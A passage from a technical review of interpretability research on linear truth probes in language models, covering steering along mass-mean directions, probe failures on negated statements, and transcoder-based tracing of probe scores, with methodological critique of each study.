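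This is stronger evidence than a changed probe output, because Marks and Tegmark measured how the model itself classified the statements. The effect also worked in both directions. General damage to the activations might make a model's answers worse, but it is unlikely to turn "false" into "true" when the intervention goes one way and "true" into "false" when it goes the other.

They preferred the direction given by the difference between the class averages, μ(true) − μ(false), which they call a mass-mean probe. It generalised better than other probes and had a larger causal effect. An invented example shows how the most accurate linear classifier can use a different direction. Suppose truth changes only the first of two coordinates, by 2 units, and the noise in the two coordinates has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The best linear classifier then uses the direction (1,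 −0.8), because subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate cancels some of the noise in the first. This increases the distance between the classes from 2 standard deviations to 3.3, but the direction is 39 degrees away from the one along which truth changes the activations. Steering along it would also change the second coordinate, which does not depend on truth.

Ravfogel and colleagues ran a related experiment on Llama-3-8B with statements about the languages people speak. Compared with true sentences, false sentences in the prompt lowered the probability of the correct answer to a later question by a factor of about 4.6. Adding three times the difference between the class averages to the activations at layer 11 tended to raise that probability, even after false context.

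That result fits the hypothesis that the model relies on a truth signal from the context. It would be stronger evidence with a random-direction control, which they don't report. The experiment also provides little evidence about depth, since a linear classifier scored above 95% in all the middle and late layers. They chose layer 11 because classification accuracy peaked there in preliminary tests, and didn't compare it with steering at other layers.

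### Negated statements

A probe that detects truth should accept "Rome is not in France" as readily as "Paris is in France". Levinstein and Herrmann reported in 2023 that truth probes trained on ordinary statements often failed to generalise to their negations.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered an explanation in *Truth Is Universal* (2024). They model the activations with two directions instead of one. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Then

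h = m + τ t + τp s + noise

where m is common to all the statements on a topic, t is a general truth direction, and s is a direction whose sign depends on negation. If a probe sees only affirmative statements in training, the difference between its class averages is 2(t + s). The signal it gets from a negated statement is then proportional to

τ (t + s) · (t − s) = τ (‖t‖² − ‖s‖²)

If s is longer than t, the probe scores false negated statements above true ones. If s and t have equal length, its accuracy on negated statements is at chance. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels s from the difference and leaves 2t. The failures are therefore compatible with a general truth direction that the probe can find only with suitable training data.

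The product τp is +1 whenever the subject and attribute belong together, as in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". A probe trained only on affirmative statements might detect only this match. The mechanism that Ravfogel and colleagues derived also detects a match between subject and attribute, and their invented texts contain no negations. This mechanism explains how a model could compute s, but a model needs a further step to combine the match with "not".

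This suggests a more informative depth curve than the usual one. A researcher could train a probe on affirmative statements at each layer and test it on negated ones. If accuracy on the negated statements rose from below 50% in early layers to above 50% in later ones, the crossing would show where the general truth direction becomes stronger than the match. Accuracy on affirmative statements might stay flat throughout.

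### Tracing a probe's score back to its causes

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) investigates which parts of a network produce a probe's score. Palit and colleagues replaced the MLPs with transcoders, which imitate an MLP's output using a small number of active features. This let them estimate how much each feature contributes to a chosen quantity later in the network. Earlier work usually traced contributions to the next token, but they also traced them to the score w · h of a mass-mean probe.

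They studied truthfulness, reasoning, sentiment and toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. For each concept, they chose a "belief" layer, where the average probe score of positive examples rises most steeply. They then removed features from the network and recorded the probe's score and the model's most likely next token. The features fell into three sets: those that mattered only to the probe, only to the next token, or to both. Removing the next-token features changed the next token in 92–100% of cases and barely affected the probe. The table shows the results for the other two sets.

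| Concept | Belief layer | Probe accuracy | Original score | Score without probe-only features | Next token changed | Score without shared features | Next token changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truthfulness | 14 | 88.2% | 41.9 | 29.8 | 25% | 2.9 | 67% |
| Reasoning | 15 | 87.6% | −21.4 | −16.4 | 0% | −11.2 | 17% |
| Sentiment | 21 | 80.1% | 28.3 | −12.1 | 0% | 0.6 | 30% |
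| Toxicity | 22 | 90.0% | 102.5 | 41.3 | 0% | 36.5 | 38% |

These interventions are good evidence that the features cause the probe's score. Palit and colleagues also conclude that models use separate mechanisms to represent a concept and to produce output. The experiment supports this less well, because they sorted the features by estimated effect before removing them, so features left out of the next-token set should already have little effect on the next token. Between 46% and 60% of the features behind each probe score were also in the next-token set, so the separation is far from complete.

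The interventions also don't test whether the model uses the probe's direction. Removing the probe-only features for toxicity cut the score by 60% without changing the next token, perhaps because that token didn't depend on the information. Truthfulness overlapped most with output. Removing the shared features eliminated 93% of its score and changed the next token in 67% of cases. This is consistent with a truth signal that influences output, although the same features could affect the next token for other reasons.

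### What rests on correlation

The belief layers come from observation. Their order, with truthfulness and reasoning in the middle layers and sentiment and toxicity near the end, doesn't by itself show that the model forms these concepts at different depths. The definition doesn't adjust for the growth of the residual stream, which can make any score rise faster in later layers. It also uses only positive examples, so a rise that negative examples share would count too.

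For toxicity, the steepest rise is at layer 22, but a probe could already detect it in the early layers. Two first-layer features that respond to insults and slurs explain much of the variation in the probe's score. It therefore seems misleading to say that the model forms the concept at layer 22.

The reasoning label matches the dataset exactly, as it did in the study by Sahoo and colleagues, because the positive examples come from HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, and the negative ones from TriviaQA. One feature occurred in the graphs of 71 reasoning prompts and none of the others, and it responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual". The probe may therefore depend partly on how HotpotQA phrases its questions. Removing features can show what produces the probe's score, but not that the score measures reasoning.

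Palit and colleagues also report that the structure of these feature networks predicts a probe's accuracy at a given layer, with a rank correlation of 0.91. No combination of concept and layer appeared in both the training and test sets. But from the middle layers on, neighbouring layers shared about 90% of their features, so a test layer often had a near-copy in the training data. The true predictive power is probably lower.

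The results replicated only partially in Llama-3.2-1B. The structure of the networks predicted differences between layers of the same concept much less well, with a correlation of 0.34 and a confidence interval that included zero. The belief layer for truthfulness was layer 1 of 16, where the probe's accuracy was 55.2%, barely above guessing. Removing the 11 or so probe-only features there had almost no effect on the score, so the ablation evidence for truthfulness comes only from Gemma.
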